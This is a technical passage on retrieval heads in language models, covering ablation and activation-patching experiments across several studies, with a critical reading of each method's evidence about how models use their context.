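As Wu and colleagues removed more heads, the model first gave only part of the needle, for example the sandwich without the park, and later invented an answer, such as going to the beach. The invented answers were fluent and relevant to the question about San Francisco, so the model could still read the question and write English. They saw similar errors in unmodified models when the retrieval heads put most of their attention on the first token, which suggests that the heads had found nothing.

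Removing retrieval heads had a smaller effect on ordinary questions than on needle tests. Wu and colleagues asked a version of Mistral-7B about news articles too recent for it to have learned the answers in training. Removing retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by up to 23.1 percent, while removing random heads had no significant effect. The model may have kept most of its performance because an article often contains several clues to the answer, whereas a needle test requires the model to reproduce one sentence.

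On general-knowledge, multi-step and arithmetic questions, removing retrieval heads hardly mattered when the model had to answer immediately. When it wrote out its reasoning first, removing them seriously hurt its performance, because it lost track of details in the question. Written reasoning becomes part of the context, and each new step has to draw on the question and on earlier steps.

Other groups have repeated the needle result with sharper contrasts. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) found 87 retrieval heads in the open model OLMo-2. Masking them cut accuracy from 100 percent to zero in texts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, while masking 87 random heads left it unchanged. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which also accepts images. It identified the top 5 percent of heads on texts of 8,000 tokens and masked them on inputs of 100,000 to 131,000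 tokens. Accuracy fell to zero for images and to 9.1 percent for text. The heads identified at different lengths overlapped only partly, but masking either set still disrupted retrieval at the other length.

Random heads are a weak comparison if they come from anywhere in the network, because retrieval heads cluster in certain layers, and removing any heads from those layers may do more harm than removing heads elsewhere. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) therefore drew the random heads from the same layers as the selected heads. In Qwen and Gemma models that had to name the next relevant item from a long list, removing the selected heads still did more harm than removing the random ones. The study also chose the heads on one set of inputs and tested them on another.

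### Scoring the question's attention

Wu's score counts only the steps at which the model writes, so it gives a head no credit for finding the right passage while the model is still reading the question. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead added up each head's attention from each question token to the passage that holds the answer, then averaged over the question tokens, so a head can score well without copying anything. They also replaced the artificial needles with 70 realistic questions about long chat histories.

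In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the 32 heads with the highest question-focused scores, about 3 percent of the model's 1,024, made it fail the needle-in-a-haystack test almost completely. Masking the top 32 heads by Wu's score caused a much smaller decline, even though Wu's score is computed from needle tests and the question-focused score isn't.

The improvement could come from the new score or from the more realistic questions, so Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects. They used each group of heads to rank passages by how much attention the heads gave them, then measured the share of relevant passages that ranked near the top. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 70.7 percent with Wu's heads, 79.7 percent with heads chosen by the new score on the old needles, and 83.2 percent with heads chosen by the new score on the realistic questions, so most of the gain came from the score. For Llama-3.1-8B,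 the three figures were closer together, at 81.5, 83.4 and 85.6 percent.

The question-focused heads did better on both this search test, which measures where heads attend, and the masking experiment, which measures whether the answer depends on those heads.

### Scoring what a head writes

Both scores measure only attention. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) argues that this misses heads that read one thing and write another. In its example, the correct answer is "Yuki", and the relevant passage connects Yuki with the Eiffel Tower. Head A puts 30 percent of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing that makes "Yuki" more likely. Head B puts only 8 percent there but makes "Yuki" much more likely, presumably because an earlier layer has brought information about Yuki to that position. A score based on attention would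 rank head A higher, and a score based on what the heads write would rank head B higher.

To calculate the new score, take the vector u by which the model's final matrix scores the correct token. In the earlier notation, the contribution of position j through a head is

φⱼ = aᵢⱼ · (u · W vⱼ)

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and W vⱼ is what the head would write if it attended only to j. Gema and colleagues add up φ over the needle and subtract what an average stretch of the same length contributes elsewhere in the text. In their illustration, a needle of 12 tokens contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 together. An average stretch of 12 tokens contributes 58.3 × 12/2,988, or about 0.23, so the head's score at that step is about 4.5.

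The subtraction makes the score favour concentrated reading. In this illustration, the rest of the text contributes twelve times as much to "Yuki" as the needle does, but the score counts that contribution as background. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss heads that combine information from many places. The score also leaves out any changes that later layers make to a head's output, which may favour heads near the end of the network.

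The highest score any head gets on Wu's measure is 0.97 on ordinary needle tests, but only 0.03 on NoLiMa, a needle benchmark whose questions can't be answered by matching words. Scores are low on NoLiMa because the token a head attends to is rarely the token the model writes.

To disable a head, Gema and colleagues replaced its query with an average query, so that its attention no longer depended on the question. The table shows how Qwen3-8B scored on ROUGE-L with 50 heads disabled, about 4 percent of the total. ROUGE-L compares the wording of the model's answer with that of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

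| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L on NoLiMa |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| At random (range over 5 to 50 heads) | 0.358–0.402 |
| Wu's score, on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Wu's score, on ordinary needles | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle, less the average elsewhere | 0.148 |
| Contribution to the answer, less the average elsewhere | 0.000 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the score includes what the head writes, so including it helps a good deal in this model. But comparing attention to the needle with attention elsewhere already does much better than Wu's score.

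Gema and colleagues also disabled the 50 heads at the bottom of the ranking, which affect the answer mainly from outside the needle, and the score stayed near the baseline. They did this to address the objection that the method is circular, since removing heads selected for favouring the right answer is bound to hurt. Nor had the model simply broken down when the top 50 were disabled, because it still performed at baseline on factual questions, such as which country Paris belongs to, and on sums such as 47 + 23.

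The results varied more in other models. Disabling 50 heads brought the score close to zero in five of the six models tested, and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, choosing heads by attention alone lowered the score more than choosing them by contribution when larger numbers of heads were disabled. With 20 disabled, the score fell to 0.118 for heads chosen by attention and to 0.369 for heads chosen by contribution.

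The heads were also tested on two benchmarks besides NoLiMa. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong questions are about where an object is after people have carried it around. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Across six models and both benchmarks, disabling these heads caused the largest drop in only 6 of 12 comparisons. On MuSiQue, disabling Wu's heads lowered accuracy more in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. The ranking of the two methods thus depends on the task as well as the model.

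### Copying the word and copying the meaning

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a similar division in plain copying. Suppose a model has to repeat the word "waxwing", which it reads as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". It can copy each token in turn, or it can fetch the meaning of the whole word and then spell it out.

They separated the two kinds of head with activation patching. They ran the model on a text that repeats a word and saved each head's output just before the second occurrence. They then inserted this output into a run on a text without the first occurrence and checked which tokens became more likely. A head that raises the probability of the word's second token, two steps ahead, is probably carrying the whole word. When the repeated sequence is random tokens instead of a word, a head that raises the probability of the next token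 is copying token by token. The two tests had few top-scoring heads in common, and their scores were uncorrelated.

In Llama-2-7B, removing the token-copying heads left the model unable to repeat nonsense but still able to translate words. Removing the meaning-copying heads impaired translation and the ability to produce synonyms and antonyms, but left exact copying intact. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly. In Pythia-6.9B, the effects of removing token-copying heads were less clear.

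The Llama models began to paraphrase when 32 token-copying heads were removed. Asked to repeat a sentence, Llama-2-7B kept the meaning but changed a preposition and the word order. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent, more compact expression.

The model could still repeat a list of ordinary English words with either group of heads removed. Each group can do this alone, so removing one at a time makes both look unnecessary, as with the two heads that copied "nine" in the museum example.

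The division isn't absolute, since one head in Llama-2-7B ranks third for copying tokens and also attends strongly to the ends of words. Olsson and colleagues earlier found a head that meets their strict definition of an induction head and also tracks the same sentence across English, French and German.

### Do the detectors find the same heads?

Different ways of ranking heads find partly overlapping groups. For each pair of rankings of the same model's heads, the table counts the heads near the top of both. It includes Zhu's contextual heads from the census of attention and two comparisons from outside needle tests. Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. In models that process images, pointing heads attend to the relevant image and writing heads write information about it.

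| Rankings compared | Model | Heads in each list | Heads in both | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's score and question-focused attention | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 | Zhang and colleagues |
| The same two | Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 32 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Contextual heads and retrieval heads | Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 5 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Contribution to the answer and activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 10 | 2 | Gema and colleagues |
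| The same two | Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 3 | Gema and colleagues |
| Pointing heads and writing heads | Several image models | 100 | 35–47 | *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) |
| Induction heads and function-vector heads | Twelve models | Top 2% | None in seven models, 5–15% in five | *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) |

Two random lists of 32 heads out of 1,024 would share one head on average, and two lists of 64 would share four. The observed overlaps of 8 and 32 are eight times as large, so the two scores clearly detect something in common. Noise explains only a small part of their disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues applied their score to three separate samples of questions, the lists of 64 shared 51 to 53 heads.

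Some pairs of rankings agree more than the overlap between their top heads suggests. In most of the twelve models, function-vector heads score at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, just below the cutoff for induction heads.

The clearest sign that the scores capture different stages of the same process comes from Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question-focused heads are in layers 17 to 20. The ten heads that contribute most to the answer are in layers 29 to 34, so the two sets don't overlap. Heads in the middle of the network may find the passage while the model reads the question, and later heads may turn the result into an answer. This would be the relay described earlier, although nobody has traced it between these heads. The write-based score's possible preference for late layers might explain part of the gap, but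 the top heads found by activation patching are also in late layers, from 22 to 35.

### What a removal proves

If removing certain heads makes a model fail a test, and removing others does not, the first group is necessary for that test. This causal evidence is much stronger than anything an attention map provides.

Activation patching, which tests one head at a time, and the write-based score agreed on only two or three heads out of ten. Gema and colleagues therefore describe their heads as causal as a group and do not claim that each is essential. The active heads may also change from one generated token to the next, as *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) argues.

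The same experiments show that the removed heads are not the only ones that use context. Qwen3-8B could still add 47 and 23 after 50 of its heads were removed. Both numbers were in the prompt, and only attention can carry them to the position where the model writes the sum, so other heads must have moved them there. Likewise, the models that Wu and colleagues tested could still answer short questions without their retrieval heads, which they could not do without using the text of the questions.

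Random removal is also weaker evidence for localisation than it appears, because it shows that the selected heads are unusual but not that the others are unused. Suppose 500 of a model's 1,152 heads each supplied a small and partly redundant share of the context. Disabling 50 random heads would remove about 22 of the 500, and the answer might not change at all. This control would therefore give nearly the same result whether context use was spread out or localised. Removing most of the other heads and keeping the selected few would better test whether those few are enough. Models distilled to keep only ten context-reading heads come closer to that test.

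Needle tests are biased towards finding that context use is concentrated in a few heads. The needle sits in one place, contains one answer and is unrelated to the surrounding text, so the model has only one thing to fetch. These tests don't measure whether removing heads also makes a model lose the many small influences that the earlier pages of a novel have on the next word.

The method of removal also matters. Replacing a head's query, as Gema and colleagues did, changes where the head reads, but the head still writes an output. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* sets that output to zero and argues that this is the stricter test. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the query was enough to bring the NoLiMa score to zero, so the drop apparently came from the loss of accurate reading.

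### Using a few heads to direct the rest

If retrieval heads locate the right passage, giving their signal more influence should improve answers. Ye and colleagues' method, DySCO, does this without training. Before each new token, it runs the model up to the middle layers and averages the attention of the question-focused heads (16 in Qwen3-8B). It selects the tokens that receive most of this attention, up to a limit of 8,192. Then it runs the whole model with attention to those tokens increased in every head.

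The increase is a constant, log β, added to the score of each selected token before the softmax. This multiplies the token's weight by β before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. With β = 2, a passage that had 10 percent of a head's attention would get 0.2/1.1, or about 18 percent.

At 128,000 tokens, DySCO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on LongBench v2, a set of hard questions about long documents, by 6.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 18 percent. It raised accuracy by 3.5 points on both CLIPPER, a test of judging whether claims about a book are true, and MRCR, a test of finding one conversation among many similar ones. Ye and colleagues had tuned the method on MRCR, so the other two results are better evidence.

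Results on an artificial task suggest why this works. The model had to follow a path through a long list of links, and its accuracy at a single step fell from above 90 percent to about 20 percent as the list grew to 32,000 tokens. At most steps, the correct link still ranked in the top 5 percent by attention from the question-focused heads, but the amount of attention it received fell sharply.

DySCO uses the 16 retrieval heads to choose tokens and then makes all heads attend to those tokens, so its success doesn't show that the retrieval heads could supply the context by themselves.

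The choice of heads matters more on some tasks than on others. On LongBench v2 at 64,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 43.4 percent unmodified, 51.2 percent when DySCO used retrieval heads to select tokens, and 47.0 percent when it used 16 random heads instead. Random heads gave almost half of the gain, so ordinary heads also carry some information about which tokens matter. On the path-following task, random heads raised the score only from 19 to 20 percent, while retrieval heads raised it to 33 percent. Selecting the tokens once at the start and keeping them throughout gave 23 percent, because each step of the path needs a different link.

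## Whether the same heads do the work each time

A head's retrieval score is an average over many tokens and texts. A score of 0.1 could mean that the head copies one token in ten of every answer, or that it copies one whole answer in ten and none of the other nine. A short list of high-scoring heads therefore doesn't show whether the same heads retrieve the answer each time, or which heads could retrieve it if the usual ones were missing.

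### Scoring heads one token at a time

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* applies Wu's test to each generated token separately. A head counts as a dynamic retrieval head at a given step if it gives its highest attention to the needle token that the model then writes. Static retrieval heads are those with the highest average scores. The needle was the sentence "The magic word is" followed by a UUID, a random string of 32 hexadecimal digits and four hyphens that no model could have learned in training.

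In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active at each step, with a standard deviation of almost 8. Across all steps, 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once.

The researchers used the Jaccard index to measure how much two groups of heads overlap. The index is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.28 between consecutive steps. For two groups of 13, that means only 5 or 6 heads stay active from one token to the next. Some of this turnover comes from changes in the number of active heads. If 5 heads are active at one step and 20 at the next, the index can't exceed 0.25, even if all 5 stay active.

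They also trained a small network to predict which heads were active from the model's final residual-stream vector at the same step, and it did well in all five models they tested (F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86). In a separate analysis, the vector also correlated strongly with the pattern of active heads one and two steps later. They interpret this as planning, but there may be a simpler explanation. The needle always has the same format, so if different heads are active at different points in it, the vector may only need to encode how far the model has got through the string.

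### How many active heads are outside the fixed list

The average Jaccard index between the active heads and the top 20 static heads was 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper cites this low value as evidence that a fixed list misses most of the heads that matter. But with 13 active heads and 20 static heads, the index can't exceed 0.65, even if all 13 active heads are on the static list.

If m heads are in both groups, the two groups contain 33 − m different heads, so

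m ÷ (33 − m) = 0.35

This gives m ≈ 8.6, so at an average step, 8 or 9 of the 13 active heads are among the top 20 static heads. Chance alone would give about 0.25.

When the researchers extended the static list to 100 heads, the index fell to 0.12. They conclude that the active heads do not simply rotate within a slightly larger fixed pool. However, the index fell because the list grew, and the same calculation puts about 12 of the 13 active heads in the top 100. The table gives the results of this calculation for all five models.

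| Model | Active heads per step | In the static top 20 | In the top 50 | In the top 100 | Active at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 12.4 | 238 of 1,024 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 149 of 672 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 18.3 | 415 of 1,152 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 172 of 1,600 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 176 of 768 |

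The overlaps are approximate because the calculation uses the average number of active heads for every step. The figures for the top 100 are more reliable because the two groups together always contain at least 100 heads. An average index of 0.1236 therefore means that they share at least 12.36 heads on average, however much the number of active heads varies.

The active heads come mostly from a fixed pool, at least for this one needle. The top 50 static heads, about 5 percent of the total in Llama-3.1-8B, include 80 to 92 percent of the active heads in these models. Which heads are active changes from token to token, and a list of only 20 heads leaves out about a third of the active ones.

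The count of 238 heads is compatible with a small pool. At least 138 of them are outside the top 100, and together these account for at most 0.6 of the 13 heads active at an average step. Some may count as active only by coincidence. For example, a head that attends to the wrong hyphen in the UUID can still count as copying a hyphen.

The paper's other argument for a wide spread is the entropy of head activity in Llama-3.1-8B, which is 3.82, or an effective number of about 45 heads. That conversion is valid only if the activity shares sum to one, and the paper's definition doesn't make clear that they do. For Llama-2-13B, the reported entropy of 4.90 would mean about 134 effective heads. But almost all of that model's activity comes from 100 heads, whose effective number would be only 100 even if they were all equally active. This inconsistency makes the figure of 45 doubtful too.

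### Masking heads while they read

To test whether the active heads matter, the researchers ran each generation step twice. The first run showed which heads were copying from the needle. They discarded the token it produced, masked those heads, and ran the step again. Llama-3.1-8B then failed at almost every text length and needle position. Masking a similar number of top static heads or random heads made it fail at only some lengths and positions.

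This comparison favours the dynamic heads because of how the researchers chose them. A dynamic head is by definition attending to the right token at the moment of masking. About 11 of the top 20 static heads are inactive at an average step, so masking static heads removes fewer heads that are copying the answer. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that the model depends on the heads that are attending to the answer, but it doesn't show that these heads are outside the static pool.

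In another experiment, the researchers masked different numbers of dynamic heads in texts of 5,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 1 to 0 as the number of masked heads rose to 20, while other heads began to copy from the needle. When 5 or more heads were masked, an average of 4.5 to 7 of these other heads came from the static top 20. This average uses only the best step in each text, so it overstates the usual amount of compensation.

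The researchers conclude that static heads cannot replace dynamic ones. But most of the dynamic heads are also on the static list, so masking them removes much of that list too. Masking 20 dynamic heads typically removes every head that was reading the needle at that step, so the test measures how well the remaining static heads can replace them.

The scoring also makes the drop look more abrupt, because an answer counts as correct only if it contains the entire UUID. If the string took 20 tokens and the model still had a 90 percent chance of writing each one correctly, it would get the whole string right only about 12 percent of the time. A model could therefore score 0 while still copying many of the tokens.

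### Questions that need several facts

Copying a random string is a narrow test, so the researchers repeated the experiments on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different passages. Here they scored a head by where it attended, whatever the model wrote:

score = attention to the supporting facts ÷ attention to the whole context, without sinks and nearby tokens

As in the needle test, the top-scoring heads changed as the model generated its answer. Masking the top-scoring heads at each step hurt performance more than masking static or random heads.

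A more practical test compared dynamic and static heads when used to search the context. Whenever the model seemed to need information, five heads selected positions in the context, and the model could then attend only to short stretches of text around them. To choose the dynamic heads, a trained predictor estimated which five would be most active at that step. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

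| Model | Dynamic heads | Static heads | Random heads | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.6% | 39.8% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.4% | 42.8% | 22.4–22.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 27.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.4% | 27.8% | 27.2–27.6% | 19.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20.2% | 18.6% | 8.2–8.6% | 17.2% |

For most of these models, using a fixed list of five heads (static heads) instead of choosing heads at each step (dynamic heads) reduces performance little. Dynamic heads were clearly better only in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.2-3B, static heads did better, and in Llama-2-13B, random heads did almost as well as either. With ten heads, the advantage in Llama-3.1-8B nearly disappeared, with dynamic heads scoring 28.6 percent and static heads 28.0 percent.

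### Backup heads

Other heads can start copying when the usual ones are disabled. Researchers first described this in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences, such as one that mentions Mary and John's trip to a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". They measured the model's preference as the correct name's score minus the other name's score.

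Three heads in the last layers, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy it. When the researchers disabled all three, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5 percent, although they had expected the task to fail.

After the removal, other heads began to affect the answer directly. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Four closely resemble the original name movers. Of the other four, two normally attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the wrong name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

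The loss after a removal can be small even when no other head has fetched the information instead. GPT-2 small also has negative heads, which lower the score of a word the model is already about to repeat from the context. In an example from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), the phrase "All's fair in love and" makes the model likely to repeat "love". A negative head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

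Suppose the name movers add 3 points to the score for "Mary" and the negative heads subtract 1, leaving 2. When an experimenter disables the name movers, the negative heads have nothing to suppress and stop subtracting. The score then falls by 2 instead of 3, although no other head has copied "Mary". McDougall and colleagues found that the two main negative heads account for 39 percent of the compensation when the name movers are removed. The rest came from other heads, including the backups, which work by a different mechanism.

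It isn't clear why models learn to compensate. Wang and colleagues suggest dropout as a cause, since this training method randomly disables parts of a network and so favors networks that have backup parts. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

The GPT-2 study also tested whether a small set of heads was sufficient. It identified 26 heads that together perform the task, including name movers, their backups and heads that detect the repeated name. These 26 preserved 87 percent of the model's preference for the correct name when every other head was replaced by its average output. They are 18 percent of the model's heads, but each was left active only at certain positions in the sentence. The feed-forward networks stayed intact and the averages kept the grammar of each sentence template, so the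 result does not show that the 26 heads could perform the task alone.

Even this set of 26 heads was incomplete, because the model had other ways to do the task. If the set included every head the model can use for the task, removing some of its members should have the same effect on the set alone as on the whole model. This held for random choices of members. But when Wang and colleagues searched for choices that made the two differ, the gap reached 87 percent of the model's original preference.

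### Three models copying a number

Models may also differ in how much they rely on particular heads. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on school arithmetic problems, giving each model a complete written solution and asking only for the final answer. The models mostly copied the last number. When the solution ended with a wrong number in a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 45", the Qwen and Llama models copied it 87 to 95 percent of the time, but Gemma usually did not.

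Liu ranked the heads by how much attention they gave to the correct answer in the solution, then disabled them. The table compares zero ablation with mean ablation.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 512 | 208 | 336 |
| Accuracy with all heads | 99.0% | 69.7% | 100% |
| Change with top 5 set to zero | −20 points | −4.9 points | 0 |
| Largest change from one head set to zero | 0 | −19.4 points | 0 |
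| Change under mean ablation | −6.5 points at most | −52 points (20 heads) | −33.5 points (20 heads) |
| Liu's description | Localised | Concentrated but compensable | Distributed |

Setting five random heads to zero did not reduce accuracy in any of the models, so the 20-point loss in Llama is specific to the selected heads. Of the 21 wrong answers Llama gave after those heads were set to zero, 14 were two or three times the correct number, as if the model had gone back to calculating the answer instead of copying it and made a mistake.

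In Qwen, accuracy was still 85.5 percent with 14 heads set to zero, but it fell to 67.5 percent with 15 and 22 percent with 20. This sudden fall suggests that the heads are redundant, and that the remaining ones can make up for those removed until too few are left.

Liu summarises such curves with K50, which appears to be the number of heads that must be removed to cause half of the accuracy loss seen with 20 removed. In a longer run on Qwen, accuracy started at 99.5 percent, so half of the loss would bring it to about 61 percent. It was 63.5 percent with 16 heads removed and 56.5 percent with 17, and Liu reports a K50 of 17. A low K50 means the loss comes early, but it may still be small. Gemma's K50 is 5, although setting its top five heads to zero lowers accuracy by only 4.9 points.

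K50 also depends on the ranking. If the ranking puts important heads low on the list, the experimenter removes many unimportant ones before reaching them, and the function looks more distributed than it is. That may have happened in Qwen, where only 6 of the top 20 heads by attention were also in the top 20 when Liu ranked them by activation patching. In Gemma, the one head whose removal lowered the score by 19.4 points is not among the five that attend most to the answer.

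The patching experiment makes Qwen's use of context look less distributed. Liu shuffled the steps of the solution, which lowered accuracy to 69.3 percent, and then replaced the outputs of 20 heads with their outputs from a run with the steps in order. Accuracy rose to 88 percent, recovering 61 percent of the loss. Liu expects 20 random heads to recover much less but does not show this.

"Distributed" here still means a fairly small group of heads. Setting 20 of Qwen's 336 heads (about 6 percent) to zero ruined the copying. Wu and colleagues found that a similar share of heads retrieves needles, and they call those heads sparse.

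### Why zero and mean ablation disagree

The head in Gemma that lowers the score by 19.4 points when set to zero lowers it by only 0.5 points when replaced by its average output. Most of its apparent importance therefore comes from that average, which is the same for every input.

Suppose a head's output along some direction averages 10 and varies between 9 and 11 depending on the number the head reads. Later layers have been trained on values near 10. Mean ablation sets the output to 10, which removes the information about the number but keeps the output in its usual range. Zero ablation shifts the output by about 10, which may disrupt the later layers even if they made no use of the number.

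For this reason, mean ablation is the better measure of context use, and it changes Liu's comparison. Llama, the localised model, loses the least, at most 6.5 points. Gemma loses the most, although setting its top five heads to zero had little effect. Llama's small loss suggests that it can copy the number without the heads that attend most to that number. Because the three profiles depend partly on the method and cover only one small model from each family, they aren't good evidence that the families differ.

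### Communities of heads

If other heads can compensate when one is removed, it makes sense to remove the whole group that might do the same job. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026, not the Wang of the GPT-2 study) looked for such groups in the model's weights, without running the model on any text.

A head can easily use what an earlier head writes if the earlier head writes in directions that the later one reads. For an earlier head with output matrix W and a later head with input matrix R, the strength of this connection is

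C = ‖RW‖ ÷ (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and C lies between 0 and 1. In GPT-2 small, Wang kept the 1,051 unusually strong connections out of 28,512 possible ones. Wang then used a standard algorithm to divide the heads into communities, which have more connections within them than between them. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads.

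Wang tested copying by giving the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. A model that can copy should predict the second block much better. The copying gain is the average surprisal in the first block minus the average in the second. Wang disabled the community's heads by mean ablation and compared the effect with that of disabling random heads, some drawn from the same layers and some from anywhere outside the community. The table shows how much of the copying gain was lost in each case.

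| Model | Heads in the community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads, outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
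| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The clearest evidence comes from GPT-2 medium, where removing the five strongest induction heads has almost no effect on copying, but removing 47 heads destroys nearly all of it. Removing random groups of the same size has little effect. Copying therefore depends on a larger group, about 12 percent of the heads, whose other members can largely replace the five strongest. An experiment that removed only those five would wrongly suggest that induction heads are unimportant.

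Wang also found that in GPT-2 small, removing the community's 25 heads that are not main induction heads destroys 72.9 percent of the gain. Wang attributes this to redundancy, which must be part of the explanation, because 39 percent of the gain survives without the five main induction heads. But some of the 25 probably supply those five with information, since an induction head needs an earlier head to record the previous token. Removing only the most important of these suppliers destroys 1.9 percent of the gain, and removing only the other 24 heads destroys 13.5 percent. Since removing all 25 destroys far more, other heads in the group can apparently supply the same information.

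The larger communities are harder to interpret. In GPT-2 large, removing 184 heads also raised the surprisal of ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the removal damaged much more than the model's ability to copy. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads from the same layers did almost as much harm as removing the community, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

In Pythia-2.8B, the community holds 443 of the 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Those layers don't have enough other heads to form a separate control group of the same size, so Wang had to include 222 heads from the community, which made up half of the control group. Removing the control group eliminated 90.5 percent of the gain, but with that much overlap, the result can't show whether the community matters more than other heads in the same layers.

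The other control avoids the overlap by taking 443 heads from outside the community, whatever their layer. Removing them destroyed only 2.9 percent of the gain, so Pythia-2.8B can copy almost normally after losing about three quarters of the heads outside the community. But this control takes more heads from layers where the community is small, and those layers may matter less for copying. The result also doesn't show that copying needs all 443 community heads, since the first control removed only half of them and destroyed almost as much of the gain as removing them all.

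## Which layers bring context in

Experimenters can also interfere with all the heads in a range of layers at once, instead of removing heads one at a time. A backup head in the same range then can't take over. But "the layer that uses the context" can refer to any of three steps. In the museum example, the document's tokens first pass through some layers in which "nine" comes to represent an opening hour. This information then moves to tokens in the question and the answer, at layers 5 and 12. The remaining layers turn what has reached the last token into a high score for "nine". These steps can happen at different depths, and most experiments measure only one of them.

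### Four ways to interfere above a given layer

A token's vector at a given layer feeds into that token's next layer, and later tokens also attend to it. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested how much this attention from later tokens matters at each depth by manipulating trained models in four ways, without further training.

The first experiment adds noise at layer k by replacing the vector of every token before the current one with a random vector of the same length, or by shuffling its entries. The layers above then run normally. The second freezes each earlier token's vector as it was at layer k, so higher layers can still attend to these tokens but no longer process them. The third swaps in vectors from another prompt. In "What is the capital of Italy?", it replaces the vectors for "Italy" at one layer with those for "France". The fourth skips attention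 in every layer above k and leaves only the feed-forward networks.

The experiments tested Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, on three tasks: naming 194 capitals, answering 1,000 questions from SQuAD (a benchmark in which the answer is a phrase in a supplied paragraph) and summarising 100 news articles. A fourth task, sums of single digits, used Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics. The table shows the layer from which each manipulation leaves performance roughly unchanged.

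| Task | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | About 15 | 20–25 | 20–25 |
| SQuAD | About 20 in Llama2, 25 in Yi, 30 in Mistral | 25–27 in Llama2, never fully in Yi or Mistral | 27 in Llama2, never fully in Yi or Mistral |
| News summaries | About 20 in Llama2, never fully in Mistral | Well below normal in Llama2 and Mistral | Similar to noise |
| Single-digit sums | 16 | Last 10% of layers | Never |

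On the capitals task, adding noise to up to the top 30 percent of layers did little harm. With noise much lower in the model, performance fell almost to chance. The change was usually abrupt, and the layer where it occurred ranged from 8 (Llama2 with freezing) to 25 (Yi with shuffled vectors).

The swap also had a clear turning point about two thirds of the way up the layers in all three models, which answered "Paris" below it and "Rome" above it.

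### How far the context itself needs processing

Freezing the context tokens' vectors at layer k tests how many layers of processing those tokens need. The current token can still attend to them at every layer, but their vectors don't change after layer k. For capitals and sums, processing the context tokens through half of the network's layers was enough.

Freezing also stops earlier tokens from passing information to one another. In the museum example, freezing below layer 5 would prevent the question's "museum" from picking up "nine". Any such transfers that capitals and sums require must therefore be complete by about the middle of the network. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) supports this with its own interventions, which showed that later layers have minimal effect on future predictions.

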